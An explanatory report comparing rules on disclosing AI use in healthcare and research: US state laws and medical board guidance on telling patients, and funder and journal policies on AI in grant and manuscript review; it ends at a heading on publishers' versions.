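### One scan under both laws

Suppose a woman has a routine chest scan. An AI program marks a small nodule as probably harmless and recommends another scan in a year. The radiologist looks at the images and agrees. An LLM then drafts a message telling her the result.

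In Texas, SB 1188 requires the radiologist to disclose his use of AI to the patient because he used it for a diagnostic purpose. It makes no difference that he agreed with the program or would have reached the same view without it, because the duty arises from using AI, whether or not it influenced him. If the program also drafted his report, he must review that too. On the broad reading of HB 149, the patient must receive a notice by the day of the scan, and the emergency exception does not apply because the scan is routine. Radiologists seldom meet their patients, so in practice the hospital would have to include the notice in its registration form.

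SB 1188 may not require anyone to disclose that the hospital used an LLM to draft the message, because drafting a letter about a settled result is not obviously diagnostic. HB 149 covers the message on the broad reading, because the hospital used the LLM in relation to her care.

In California, the hospital need not tell the patient that AI read the scan. It must tell her that AI wrote the message, and include contact instructions, unless a clinician read the message before it went out. The radiologist's review of the scan does not count, even if it confirmed everything in the message.

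| Use of AI | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads the scan and the radiologist agrees | Must disclose | No duty |
| AI drafts the message and a clinician reads it | Must disclose on the broad reading of HB 149 | No duty |
| AI drafts the message and nobody reads it | Must disclose on the broad reading of HB 149 | Must label, with contact instructions |

The California patient may be told that AI wrote her letter but not that AI affected her diagnosis. This makes more sense if the aim is to catch errors that no human has had a chance to catch. An LLM could write "no follow-up needed" when the radiologist had recommended another scan, and if nobody read the message before it was sent, only the patient could question it. If the aim were to tell patients what is material to their care, the result would be strange, because the reading of the scan matters much more than the wording of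 the letter.

The Texas approach has the opposite weakness, because a line on a registration form would probably not prompt a patient to ask for a second reading if the program and the radiologist both missed a dangerous nodule. If she later found out about the cancer, she would at least know from the form that AI may have been involved and that her lawyer should ask about it.

### San Diego's label on reviewed drafts

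UC San Diego Health, a university hospital system, labels AI-drafted messages that California's AB 3030 exempts from disclosure. In April 2023, more than a year before the law passed, the health system began a pilot with Epic, which makes electronic record systems. GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages, and physicians edited and sent them. After an ethics review by its AI committee, the health system marked the replies as automatically generated and reviewed by a physician, as UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot* reports.

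The label reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. Naming the physician makes clear who is responsible for the message. The label doesn't indicate which part the software wrote, and "generated automatically" could also describe a form letter. If AB 3030 applied, the label might not satisfy it, because the law requires a statement that generative AI produced the message.

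The committee did not find the decision obvious. Clinicians already use stock phrases and other writing shortcuts without telling anyone, and some members thought mentioning generative AI might worry patients. Researchers have since studied patients' reactions by experiment. Three of the system's leaders argued for a label because AI-assisted replies may stand out, especially when they differ from a clinician's usual style. Patients who noticed might doubt that the replies were authentic and trust their doctor less.

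The concern about style was reasonable. In an earlier comparison by San Diego researchers, a panel of health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' answers 79% of the time and rated them more empathetic. A patient used to two-line replies may well wonder about three warm paragraphs. This reason for disclosure would weaken if the software learned to imitate each doctor, but a patient who found out about the software some other way could still feel misled. The leaders favor disclosure mainly to preserve trust, and rely on the physician's review for safety.

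Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale write in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025) that hundreds of institutions adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on disclosure, and they ask professional organisations to help write some. By September 2024, about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using the tool, according to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024). Officials at several of those systems acknowledged that they did not tell patients they were using it. In California, AB 3030 allows this as long as a clinician reads each draft.

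### AB 1979 and the clinician's judgment

California's 2026 Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979), by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, is meant to directly protect clinicians' judgment when AI advises them, but it does not require anyone to tell patients about the AI. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the association's president said in a National Nurses United statement that corporations "want machines to overrule us".

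Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly, but only 62% with advice from a systematically biased AI model. The study is good evidence that human review of AI advice may fail. It also shows a limit of disclosure, since telling patients about the model would not have improved the diagnoses.

The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The March version would have banned AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). Taken literally, this would have stopped a radiologist from using software to look for nodules. Bonta replaced this wording after strong opposition.

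According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) from May, the replacement would have required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on the output of clinical decision support, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on it. Each violation could have cost up to $2,500 as unfair competition. The board's staff called the bill's goal "laudable" but recommended no position, and suggested the board consider whether the bill struck the right balance.

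The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show two further changes. First, the professional had only to retain "the ability to exercise" independent judgment, not to exercise it. Then the legislature dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI, and required organisations to take "reasonable steps" instead of ensuring the result. By August, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) no longer mentioned the $2,500 penalty, and the board's position was neutral. The analysis still listed more than thirty opponents, including hospital groups, Epic and many chambers of commerce, although many of these opponents would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended. The board had supported AB 3030, which had no listed opponents.

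Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), keeps the duty to take reasonable steps. It also bars organisations from using AI to independently do work that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it. The new section contains no duty to tell patients anything. GovBuddy's summary says the law adds a disclaimer requirement for patient messages, but that requirement comes from AB 3030. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

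The change from "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise" matters most. A radiologist who accepts every suggestion without looking at the images still has the ability to disagree, so the hospital may have complied fully. The clinicians in the study Bonta cited could presumably have disagreed with the biased model, but their accuracy fell anyway. The final law therefore does little about automation bias. It is more useful against an employer that prevents disagreement, for example by disciplining nurses who override an alert or giving radiologists too little time to look at each scan.

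The ban on AI working independently may add less than it appears to, because only a licensed person may practise medicine in California and the board had already taken the view that AI may not diagnose or treat patients. But the new law makes the organisation that deploys the tool clearly responsible, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. The boards are also more likely to hear about these violations than about a missed notice to a patient, because a nurse whose employer forbids her to override the software knows about it and has a reason to complain.

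A companion bill, AB 2575, proposed disclosure to clinicians instead. Another *Legislative Analysis* from the Medical Board of California (2026) describes the bill's April version, which would require organisations to give anyone using clinical decision support a written account of its intended use, inputs, known risks and performance, and to tell them that they may override it. Employers could not punish a worker solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. Opponents argued that the bill would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements". The proposed notice is long, but a clinician who knows that a tool performs badly on patients like the one she is treating can act on that at once, whereas the patient could at most ask her about it.

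## Medical boards: guidance on patients and records

A medical board licenses doctors, issues guidance on practice, investigates complaints and disciplines doctors who fall short. Because it regulates doctors and not software, it can suspend a doctor who used an AI tool carelessly but cannot make the manufacturer repair the tool. Boards in Texas and California also help enforce their states' laws on telling patients about AI. Where no such law exists, a board has to rely on general professional standards and its own guidance.

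### The Federation's recommendations

In April 2024, delegates from the 70 American state medical and osteopathic boards adopted recommendations on AI, which the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024) released in May. The full report, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), does not bind the boards or the doctors they license, but a board may well consult it when judging a doctor's use of AI.

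The report makes doctors responsible for how they respond to AI advice. A doctor who follows the advice should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from it should write down why. The report adds that the reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. That seems too strict when two treatments are sound. If the software recommends surgery but the patient prefers physiotherapy, the doctor has a good reason to depart from the advice, even though surgery would also have met the standard of care.

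The Federation wants doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI, and what their tools can and cannot do. This goes further than American consent law usually does. The committee presumably knew this, because one of its two outside experts was Sara Gerke, the law professor who thinks current consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

The report also says doctors should obtain consent before applying a tool to a patient's care, because they may enter the patient's data into it. A summary on JD Supra calls the report unequivocal on this point, but the report's reasoning doesn't cover every use of a tool. It would require consent before a doctor uses software to read a patient's scan, but not before the doctor asks a chatbot a general question about blood clots.

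The report leaves the details to the boards. It recommends that they write clear disclosure guidelines that avoid "unnecessary administrative burden", and warns them against over-regulation.

### What American boards have adopted

Oregon's board adopted a short statement of philosophy on 4 April 2024, so it was probably not responding to the Federation. The Oregon Medical Board (2024) expects doctors to have basic AI literacy, to guard against bias and not to rely too heavily on AI. They should also be able to explain a tool's capabilities and limitations, but the statement does not specify to whom, and it does not mention consent or medical records. Much of it encourages doctors to take up AI, which the board expects to raise the standard of care.

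The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) began in almost the same words as Oregon's statement, but the board's August 2025 revision is much more demanding than Oregon's. Patients "must be informed when AI is used in their care", and the doctor must explain the AI's role, its limitations or uncertainty, and the doctor's own responsibility for the final decision. The policy does not mention consent to AI or require a note in the record.

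New Mexico's trigger is very broad. The policy covers workflow management as well as diagnosis, and it gives an email spam filter as an example of a simple AI tool. A spam filter is probably not part of a patient's "care", but software that sorts patients' messages by urgency is harder to classify because it may affect how soon a sick patient gets an answer.

The American Medical Association's November 2024 paper, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, describes a federal rule that required developers of electronic record systems, starting in 2025, to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied. The rule did not cover public chatbots, so a New Mexico doctor who consults one has to find out its limitations herself before she can explain them.

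Other boards have dealt with narrower points. The North Carolina Medical Board (2018) amended its position on medical records in January 2026, and now specifically makes doctors responsible for the accuracy of notes that AI helped to produce. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence, according to slides from the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). The Medical Board of California heard a presentation from the Federation in February 2026, but in May it still described its position as applying the ordinary standard of care.

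The Federation has begun work on guidance again. A new workgroup is to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, and its subjects include consent, disclosure and documentation (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

### New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (March 2026) ties disclosure to risk. For low-risk AI, a simple statement about how the doctor uses it and protects the patient's data is enough. For "high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions", the doctor must explicitly inform the patient. The council does not define the two categories. It expects doctors to know which of their digital tools involve AI, so a doctor could not easily justify failing to disclose by saying she did not know a tool used it.

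New Zealand doctors need informed consent when an AI tool records the consultation, when identifiable details leave the main medical record or are used to train an AI system, and when AI plays a significant role in diagnosis, treatment or the delivery of care. The doctor must then explain how refusing would affect the patient's care, and record whether the patient consented.

In Australia, what practitioners should tell patients about AI depends more on how the tool uses patient data. *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, from the national health professions regulator, Ahpra (last reviewed August 2024), advises practitioners to tell patients about their use of AI. Practitioners can say little about software that helps interpret a scan but should say more about a tool that records the consultation. They need consent when a tool requires the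 patient's personal data, and should "ideally" note the patient's response. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) also directs clinicians to Ahpra's guidance.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, is the least specific of the three. Its undated web page *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* says it is "important to discuss" such technologies with patients, including other options and any uncertainties. The page has no separate rule on consent to AI or on recording its use. The council is firmer about faults, saying doctors "must" report incidents in which a device, including software, puts someone's safety at risk. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the British regulators, has found that guidance for health and care staff who use AI is limited and covers only a few disciplines.

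Britain may soon expect doctors to tell patients more about the use of AI. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (MHRA, 2026) presents the recommendations of a national commission set up by the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator. They include a "new expectation to be informed", with a proportionate approach to telling patients. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

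Malaysia's medical council issued more than ten pages of guidance on AI in January 2025. MIMS's *AI in healthcare* describes the council as one of the few regulators to have done so, and reports that the guidance stresses the need for doctors to understand an AI tool well enough to explain decisions to patients.

| | Tell the patient? | Consent to AI? | AI use in the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB | Should | Should, before applying a tool | Yes, with how the doctor used the output |
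| Oregon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New Mexico | Must | Not covered | Not covered |
| New Zealand | Must if high-risk; a simple statement if low-risk | In three situations | Should, if AI influences a decision |
| Australia | Should | If the tool needs personal data | Ideally, the patient's response on consent |
| United Kingdom | "Important to discuss" | General consent rules only | No specific rule |

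The doctor in the earlier example suspected a muscle strain, asked an LLM, and ordered a scan after reading that a clot would also fit the symptoms. In Oregon she has no specific duty to tell anyone she used the LLM. In New Mexico she must tell the patient but doesn't have to record it. In Australia she needs the patient's consent if she typed in his personal data, though a bare list of common symptoms may not count as personal data.

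In New Zealand the doctor should record the LLM's part in her decision, and must tell the patient if this counts as high-risk use. It is less clear whether she needed his consent. The LLM played a significant role in the diagnosis, but she could not know that it would until she had read its answer. If consent depended on the answer, doctors would often discover too late that they should have asked. The guidance works better if consent depends on what the doctor asks the LLM to do. A request for possible diagnoses would then need consent even if the LLM only repeated her first guess.

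### Why a note is different from telling the patient

A patient who learns during the appointment that the doctor is using AI can ask questions or request a second opinion. A note in the record mainly helps people who read it later, such as the next doctor, an investigator or a lawyer. Patients can often get their own records, but those who don't suspect that AI was involved have little reason to check.

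The note is usually better evidence, however. A patient in pain may forget what the doctor said about the AI, and the doctor may forget which ideas came from it, as people in the writing experiment did after a week. A note made on the day can record what the AI advised and what the doctor thought of the advice. A doctor who uses an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from a recording of the consultation, still has to write this part herself, because the recording would not include a question she typed into a chatbot after the patient had left.

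Boards are also used to disciplining doctors over records. FSMB found that inadequate records were a basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019. A board could treat a missing note about AI as another gap in a poor record, but it might have to argue at length that the doctor should have told the patient about the AI. But doctors write their own notes, so a doctor who relied improperly on a chatbot can leave that out, much as a judge in Kerala can leave a forbidden use out of the court's log.

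New Zealand asks doctors to record their reasons, as well as mention AI, when the use of AI is outside usual practice, or when they do not follow an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient's care. For example, software might mark a nodule as suspicious and the doctor might decide against a biopsy. If the nodule proves to be cancer, her note will help an investigator tell whether she considered the software's finding and disagreed with it or overlooked it.

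This creates an incentive to agree with the software. A doctor who accepts the suggestion only has to record that she used AI, while one who rejects it may have to write a paragraph that a lawyer could later challenge. That may be enough to sway a close decision at the end of a long shift, and doctors are already prone to automation bias. UNESCO's worry about judges who explain only why they departed from a suggested outcome applies here too. New Zealand limits the problem by asking for reasons only when the stakes are significant. The Federation is fairer in expecting a doctor to have a rationale for following the advice as well, but it specifically calls for a written one only when she departs from it. Requiring a one-line reason in both cases would remove most of the incentive.

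### Do patients have a right to know?

New Mexico's policy makes the most direct argument for telling patients about the use of AI. It bases the duty on autonomy and gives patients "a right to know" how AI has influenced their care. On this view, doctors owe patients the information because it concerns the patients' own care, whether or not they can act on it. The Federation adds that silence about AI can undermine trust.

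Patients seem to want to know about AI use in their care. The British commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and the MHRA reports broad support for AI in health care on several conditions, including openness about when and how clinicians use it. But wanting information does not by itself create a right to it, whether the information is about AI or about how much a surgeon slept last night. Michelle Mello's group uses a stricter consent test, which covers only what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision to accept the care.

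Opponents point out that doctors have never disclosed every tool. Stanford Health Policy gives the good example of the automatic electrocardiogram reader, which hardly anyone mentions even though it can influence treatment. The precedent is persuasive when the doctor can check the output herself, as she can by looking at the heart trace. It is much less persuasive for an opaque risk score, because if she cannot tell why the software rates a patient as high-risk, her training does less to protect the patient from its mistakes.

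Another objection is that a notice adds little if the patient cannot refuse. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, an article on Britain's National Health Service, argues that existing consent law is adequate for AI. It also questions whether the service can always offer care without AI to patients who refuse it, as the World Health Organization's position would require. Hospitals do not offer manual alternatives to everything they have automated, and they may not offer one to AI. A patient who cannot refuse AI but is told about it could still ask the doctor to take a second look, though a general notice like those Texas allows is unlikely to prompt her to.

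General notices will also become less informative as AI spreads. If nearly every doctor uses it for something, "we use AI" will be true of nearly every appointment. Oregon's board expects doctors who use AI carefully to detect more and make fewer mistakes than other doctors. If the board is right, a reasonable patient may eventually care more about being told that a doctor did not use AI than that the doctor did.

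The argument for a patient's right to know is most convincing when AI changes the patient's care in a way the doctor cannot readily check. Doctors should also answer truthfully when patients ask about AI. Neither reason justifies notifying patients about every program a clinic uses.

Regulators and professional bodies have proposed several criteria for deciding which uses of AI to disclose. New Zealand's criteria are a use's risk and its influence on clinical decisions. The Federation uses a similar scale to decide how closely boards should examine a doctor's use of AI, with more scrutiny the closer a tool comes to practising medicine. Australia gives more weight to what happens to the patient's data. The RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, focuses on giving patients a meaningful way to opt out of AI that records consultations, reuses their data or generates content directly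 for them.

These criteria can conflict. An AI scribe poses a modest clinical risk but records a private conversation, and the patient can easily refuse it because the doctor can type the notes. Software that reads scans may pose a much greater risk, but the hospital may be unable to work without it. It would make sense to use risk to decide what to tell patients, and to ask for consent only where they can refuse, because patients have no real choice if the hospital will use the software anyway.

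### Complaints and discipline

Medical boards mostly learn about a doctor's use of AI through complaints, and a patient who was never told about the AI can't easily complain about it. The patient may complain about a missed cancer, for example, and the board may discover the use of AI only when it requests the records. The doctor's failure to disclose it would then probably be a minor charge in a case about poor care.

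The best figures on complaints come from Britain, where HSJ's *First complaints made over clinician use of AI* first reported them (summarised in Patient Safety Learning, 2026). The General Medical Council received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025, each against a different doctor, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at initial triage and investigated two. By July 2026 it had closed one investigation and the other was continuing. The nursing and midwifery regulator had received five such referrals since the start of 2025 and fully investigated one.

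Two of the eight AI complaints led to investigations, which is a higher rate than usual, since the council closes 90% of all complaints at triage, according to RCGP (2026). But if each AI complaint had the usual 10% chance of going further, two or more of the eight would do so about 19% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. The summary also doesn't include details of what the doctors allegedly did, so it is unclear whether any of them failed to tell patients about AI.

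The General Medical Council (GMC) can impose heavy penalties. *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors* reports 160 tribunals in 2025, which led to 48 doctors losing their registration and 68 suspensions. New Mexico's policy lists penalties from a letter of concern to loss of the licence. Under that policy patients "must" be told, so a board there could bring a case solely for failure to disclose. Oregon's board would have to rely on a more general duty.

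No case of a medical board disciplining a doctor for not telling a patient about AI seems to have attracted public attention. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, since American boards discipline doctors state by state. The Federation's new group will instead focus on AI tools that do clinical work with little or no direct supervision by a physician. If a company runs such a tool without a doctor, a patient may have no licensed person to complain about.

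## Research funders: bans on AI in grant review

Grant reviewers mostly may not use AI when forming a judgment, although judges and doctors generally may, whether or not they have to disclose it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has banned reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques since 2023. The large British and European public funders allow reviewers little more than help with language. A reviewer who disclosed using AI to assess an application would therefore be admitting a breach.

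### How reviewers judge an application

At NIH, at least three scientists from a review panel read each application, write critiques of its strengths and weaknesses, and give it scores from 1 to 9. The panel usually discusses the better half of its applications, and then every member scores them, including those who wrote no critique. Applicants can read the critiques afterwards. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains that NIH staff consider the critiques and scores alongside the agency's priorities and budget when they propose which projects to fund.

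The critiques now matter more than usual because most applicants will get three of them and no discussion. Panels missed many meetings when government funding lapsed in 2025, and they now discuss only 30–35% of applications in most meetings. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends this arrangement because more than 35,000 applications were already awaiting the January 2027 round, compared with a record 33,640 for May 2026. The volume of applications probably also makes reviewers more tempted to use AI summaries.

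A grant application describes research that the applicants have not yet done, so a rival who saw it could do the work first. It also contains personal information about the research team, and sometimes a company's trade secrets or an unpatented invention. In many countries, making an invention public too early destroys the right to a patent. NIH adds that confidentiality lets reviewers speak candidly to one another.

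### The NIH ban

Some reviewers quickly adopted ChatGPT. STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* describes a conference where scientists called it a major time saver because a reviewer could paste in an applicant's abstract and aims and ask for an evaluation. Siegle of the University of Pittsburgh, who attended, later joined colleagues in warning NIH that allowing this would set "a dangerous precedent".

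NIH announced its ban on 23 June 2023 in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, which bars reviewers from using LLMs and other generative AI for "analyzing and formulating peer review critiques" of grant applications and contract proposals. Reviewers also may not share "content or original concepts" from an application with an online AI tool. Including "original concepts" is useful because a reviewer can give away an idea without pasting any text. For example, asking a chatbot whether anyone has tried a particular drug against a particular tumour may reveal the whole point of the application.

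NIH reasons that an AI tool needs substantial detail about an application to critique it, and that nobody can guarantee where that detail will go or who will see it. Reviewers may not share application material with anyone without permission from the NIH officer running the meeting. On this reasoning, uploading the material to an AI tool is a breach even if nothing leaks and the critique is excellent.

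NIH reviewers must sign a confidentiality agreement before they can see any applications. According to NIH's *Internet Assisted Review (IAR) for Reviewers User Guide* (2025), the agreement has since August 2023 included a promise not to share application content with "any unapproved third-party platforms", including generative AI, unless the officer authorises it. Reviewers sign under a federal law that punishes knowing and wilful false statements with up to five years in prison. A reviewer who signed sincerely but later broke the promise would be hard to prosecute under that law, because the promise was not false when it was made.

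Other sanctions are more likely. NIH may inform the reviewer's university, end the reviewer's service, or refer the case to investigators. It may also seek to have the reviewer suspended or debarred across the government, which would cut off access to federal grants and could end a research career.

NIH does not appear to have replaced or relaxed the ban. NIH (2026) repeated it in May in a list of reminders about AI. The 2023 notice allows exceptions for technology that meets accessibility needs, but the reviewer must first tell the officer which technology they will use. This disclosure rule is sensible because the officer can refuse before any text leaves the reviewer's computer.

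### Rules at other funders

In its *Notice to Research Community* (2023), the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research across most of the sciences, prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals or review information to "non-approved" generative AI tools. It treats anything uploaded to a tool outside the agency's firewall as entering the public domain. NSF could let reviewers use AI by approving a tool, without rewriting the rule. *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the agency had approved no tools for proposals when the notice came out. A spokesperson told FedScoop that NSF had approved commercial tools only for public information. No later approval for reviewers seems to have become public.

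UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's public research councils, lets reviewers use generative AI only to refine the language of their reviews. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* bars them from entering any part of an application into an AI tool, or using AI to understand, summarise or evaluate it. The ban also limits language editing, because a good review is specific and usually describes the applicant's plan. A reviewer who pastes the review into a chatbot for polishing may therefore disclose the plan.

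The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research on behalf of the European Union, bases its rules in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) on two principles: reviewers must keep proposals confidential and must not delegate the evaluation. Reviewers may use AI to search for information on a proposal's topic or to polish their prose. They may not have it draft a review, even if they rewrite the draft afterwards, or ask it whether their own review misses anything important.

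| What the reviewer does | NIH | NSF | UKRI | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the proposal into a public chatbot | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Has a model on her own computer summarise it | Banned | Unclear | Banned | Banned |
| Has a public chatbot polish a review that reveals nothing from the proposal | Banned | Probably banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Asks a public chatbot about published work on the topic | Unclear | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

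Charities' rules also vary. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* lets reviewers use AI to check whether someone has already done the research, which UKRI's wording rules out. Heart Research UK bans generative AI from every part of expert review, apparently even for correcting grammar. A scientist who reviews for several funders could easily break one funder's rule by following another's.

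### A model on the reviewer's own computer

The strongest challenge to the NIH ban is that some generative AI models work offline. Hall (2024), in *Understanding the role of AI in Peer Review*, told health research funders that such models do not violate confidentiality.

This is a correct reply to NIH's stated reasoning, because the application never leaves the reviewer's laptop. She would still break the 2023 notice, which bans any use of LLMs for critiques, but she might keep the promise she signed, since her own laptop is not a third-party platform.

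An online service that promises to keep no data is a harder case because the application still goes to a company, and the applicant has to trust its promise and the reviewer's choice of settings. The ERC accepts a university's internal AI system if contracts rule out storage by the provider, training on the data and unauthorised access, but reviewers still may not use it to evaluate applications.

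British funders already trust such contracts for their own staff. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which UKRI and Wellcome both signed, says funders may process applications with AI tools that have enterprise data protection. Wellcome gives eligibility checks as an example. A funder has good reason to trust a contract it negotiated more than a reviewer's private account. But that supports giving reviewers an approved tool, much as one machine learning conference has let some reviewers use privacy-compliant LLMs. Confidentiality alone therefore can't justify keeping AI out of review altogether.

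A ban on private tools therefore needs another reason, and the best candidate is that funders want the reviewer's own judgment. The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* (2023) notes that NIH picks reviewers for their individual expertise and opinions. The ERC turned this idea into a rule. It says a reviewer may not have a model on her own computer summarise a proposal, even if no data leave the computer, because understanding the whole proposal is a core part of her task.

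NIH asks three reviewers for critiques partly so that one can notice what another missed. If all three consult the same model, they may repeat the same mistake, and the panel will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

This reasoning supports a ban on AI summaries and drafts better than it supports the ERC's other prohibitions. Suppose a reviewer reads a proposal closely, writes her critique, and then uses a model on her laptop to look for problems she missed. The output includes a point about the control group being too small, and she checks and agrees. The ERC would count this as delegation, even though she has done all the work it wanted from her and caught an error that could have wasted public money. But it would let her use a secure local tool to expand her bullet points into paragraphs, provided the tool adds no new judgments. That condition is hard to meet, because a model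 that expands "sample too small" will tend to add a reason, which may not be hers. The ERC seems aware of this difficulty, since it says it would rather have the bullet points.

UKRI's list of measures it is introducing from October 2026 includes a trial of whether AI could do some of the assessing. The trial will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions actually made. This is consistent with banning reviewers' private use of AI, because a funder can test a tool, apply it to every application and tell applicants about it. But the trial can only measure agreement with past panels, so a model that had learned the panels' prejudices would score well.

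### Why applicants can disclose and reviewers can't

Funders treat applicants differently from reviewers. UKRI expects applicants to disclose substantive uses of generative AI, such as developing a hypothesis or writing an abstract, but not its use for translation or improving their English. It promises that disclosure will not affect the assessment, and it forbids reviewers to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. Wellcome requires applicants to declare substantive use, and NSF encourages them to.

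NIH advises applicants to describe their use of AI clearly, but it will not consider an application if AI substantially developed the application or any section of it. An applicant who honestly reported heavy use would therefore give NIH a reason to reject the application. So honesty depends less on whether someone is an applicant or a reviewer than on whether the use is permitted.

A ban may deter reviewers from using AI, but it also gives those who break it a strong reason to keep quiet, and the forbidden uses are the ones a funder would most want to hear about. Suppose a reviewer pastes an application into ChatGPT the night before a panel meeting and then regrets it. If he tells the NIH officer, the agency can discard his critique and warn the applicant that her idea has gone to an outside company. But he also risks his place on the panel, a letter to his university and possibly his own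 funding. If he says nothing, nobody is likely to find out.

A ban on uploading applications to AI tools can still be justified even if it discourages reviewers from admitting AI use, because an admission comes too late to keep the application confidential and a flat ban is easy to understand. The discouragement is a more serious problem with private tools, where nothing has leaked and the funder mainly needs to know how far to rely on the critique. NIH could reduce the problem by treating reviewers leniently if they promptly admit using AI. It already has reviewers certify conflicts of interest after the meeting as well as before, so it could ask about AI at the same time. Some medical journals ask reviewers whether they used AI, though a truthful answer is much easier to give when at least some uses are allowed.

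### Australia's breaches and its new question

No major funder seems to have published figures on how often reviewers break these rules. NIH wrote in May 2026 that it had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI that affected research integrity, but gave no count and did not single out reviewers.

The best-known suspected breach involved the Australian Research Council (ARC). In June 2023 a researcher found the words "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT, at the bottom of a review of a grant application to the council. The researcher's university complained, and the review was gone from the assessment afterwards, according to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could "compromise integrity"*. Several other applicants suspected that AI had partly written the reviews of their applications. Brandon How's *Minister puts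 ARC on notice after ChatGPT used in grant assessments* reports that the education minister told the council to reform its oversight. The council banned reviewers from using generative AI on 7 July, but wouldn't tell journalists whether it had found any reviewers using it.

In April 2026 the council replaced the ban with a limited permission and a disclosure rule. ARC (2026) allows reviewers to use generative AI for grammar, spelling, formatting and readability, and says the council will ask them about their use. Reviewers still may not use AI to help form an opinion of an application, or enter any part of the application into a public tool. They can now safely disclose that a chatbot fixed their spelling, but if they had it summarise the proposal, they must still either admit breaking the rules or lie. The council will therefore probably learn much more about reviewers' use of AI for spelling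 than about their use of it to judge applications.

The council also removes any review it suspects of inappropriate AI use, before an investigation has confirmed the suspicion. This protects the applicant while a funding round is under way, but a false positive would deprive the applicant of a genuine expert opinion. The researcher behind ARC Tracker, the social media account that first publicised the 2023 reviews, suggested to Research Professional News that applicants should be able to flag "zombie reviews", which merely repeat the application back to them. An applicant can recognise such a review without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the complaint would be valid either way. Flagging would not catch a reviewer who submitted a sharp critique written by a chatbot.

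## Medical journals: asking reviewers to declare AI use

Medical journals restrict reviewers' use of AI almost as tightly as research funders do, but some also ask every reviewer whether they used it. The American Medical Association's 13 JAMA Network journals have asked since 2023, and the highest rate of declared use at any of them was 0.9%. In another publisher's survey, about half of reviewers said they had used AI in peer review. The two figures measure different things, which explains much of the gap but probably not all of it.

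### The editors' committee

Most medical journals subscribe to the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI. They must also keep the manuscript confidential, which may prevent them from uploading it to a tool that can't assure confidentiality, unless the journal explicitly allows this. Reviewers who use AI "should disclose its use to the journal" and make sure the content is appropriate and valid.

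A reviewer who asks permission to use AI has already told the editor about it, so a later disclosure can only add how the reviewer used it. Disclosure therefore matters most at journals that already permit some uses, because reviewers there do not need to ask.

ICMJE asks reviewers to tell the journal about any use of AI in a review, with no exception for correcting spelling. Reviewers don't have to tell the authors. ICMJE does not specify what a disclosure should contain, how an editor should check it, or what should happen to a reviewer who doesn't disclose.

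### Three publishers' versions

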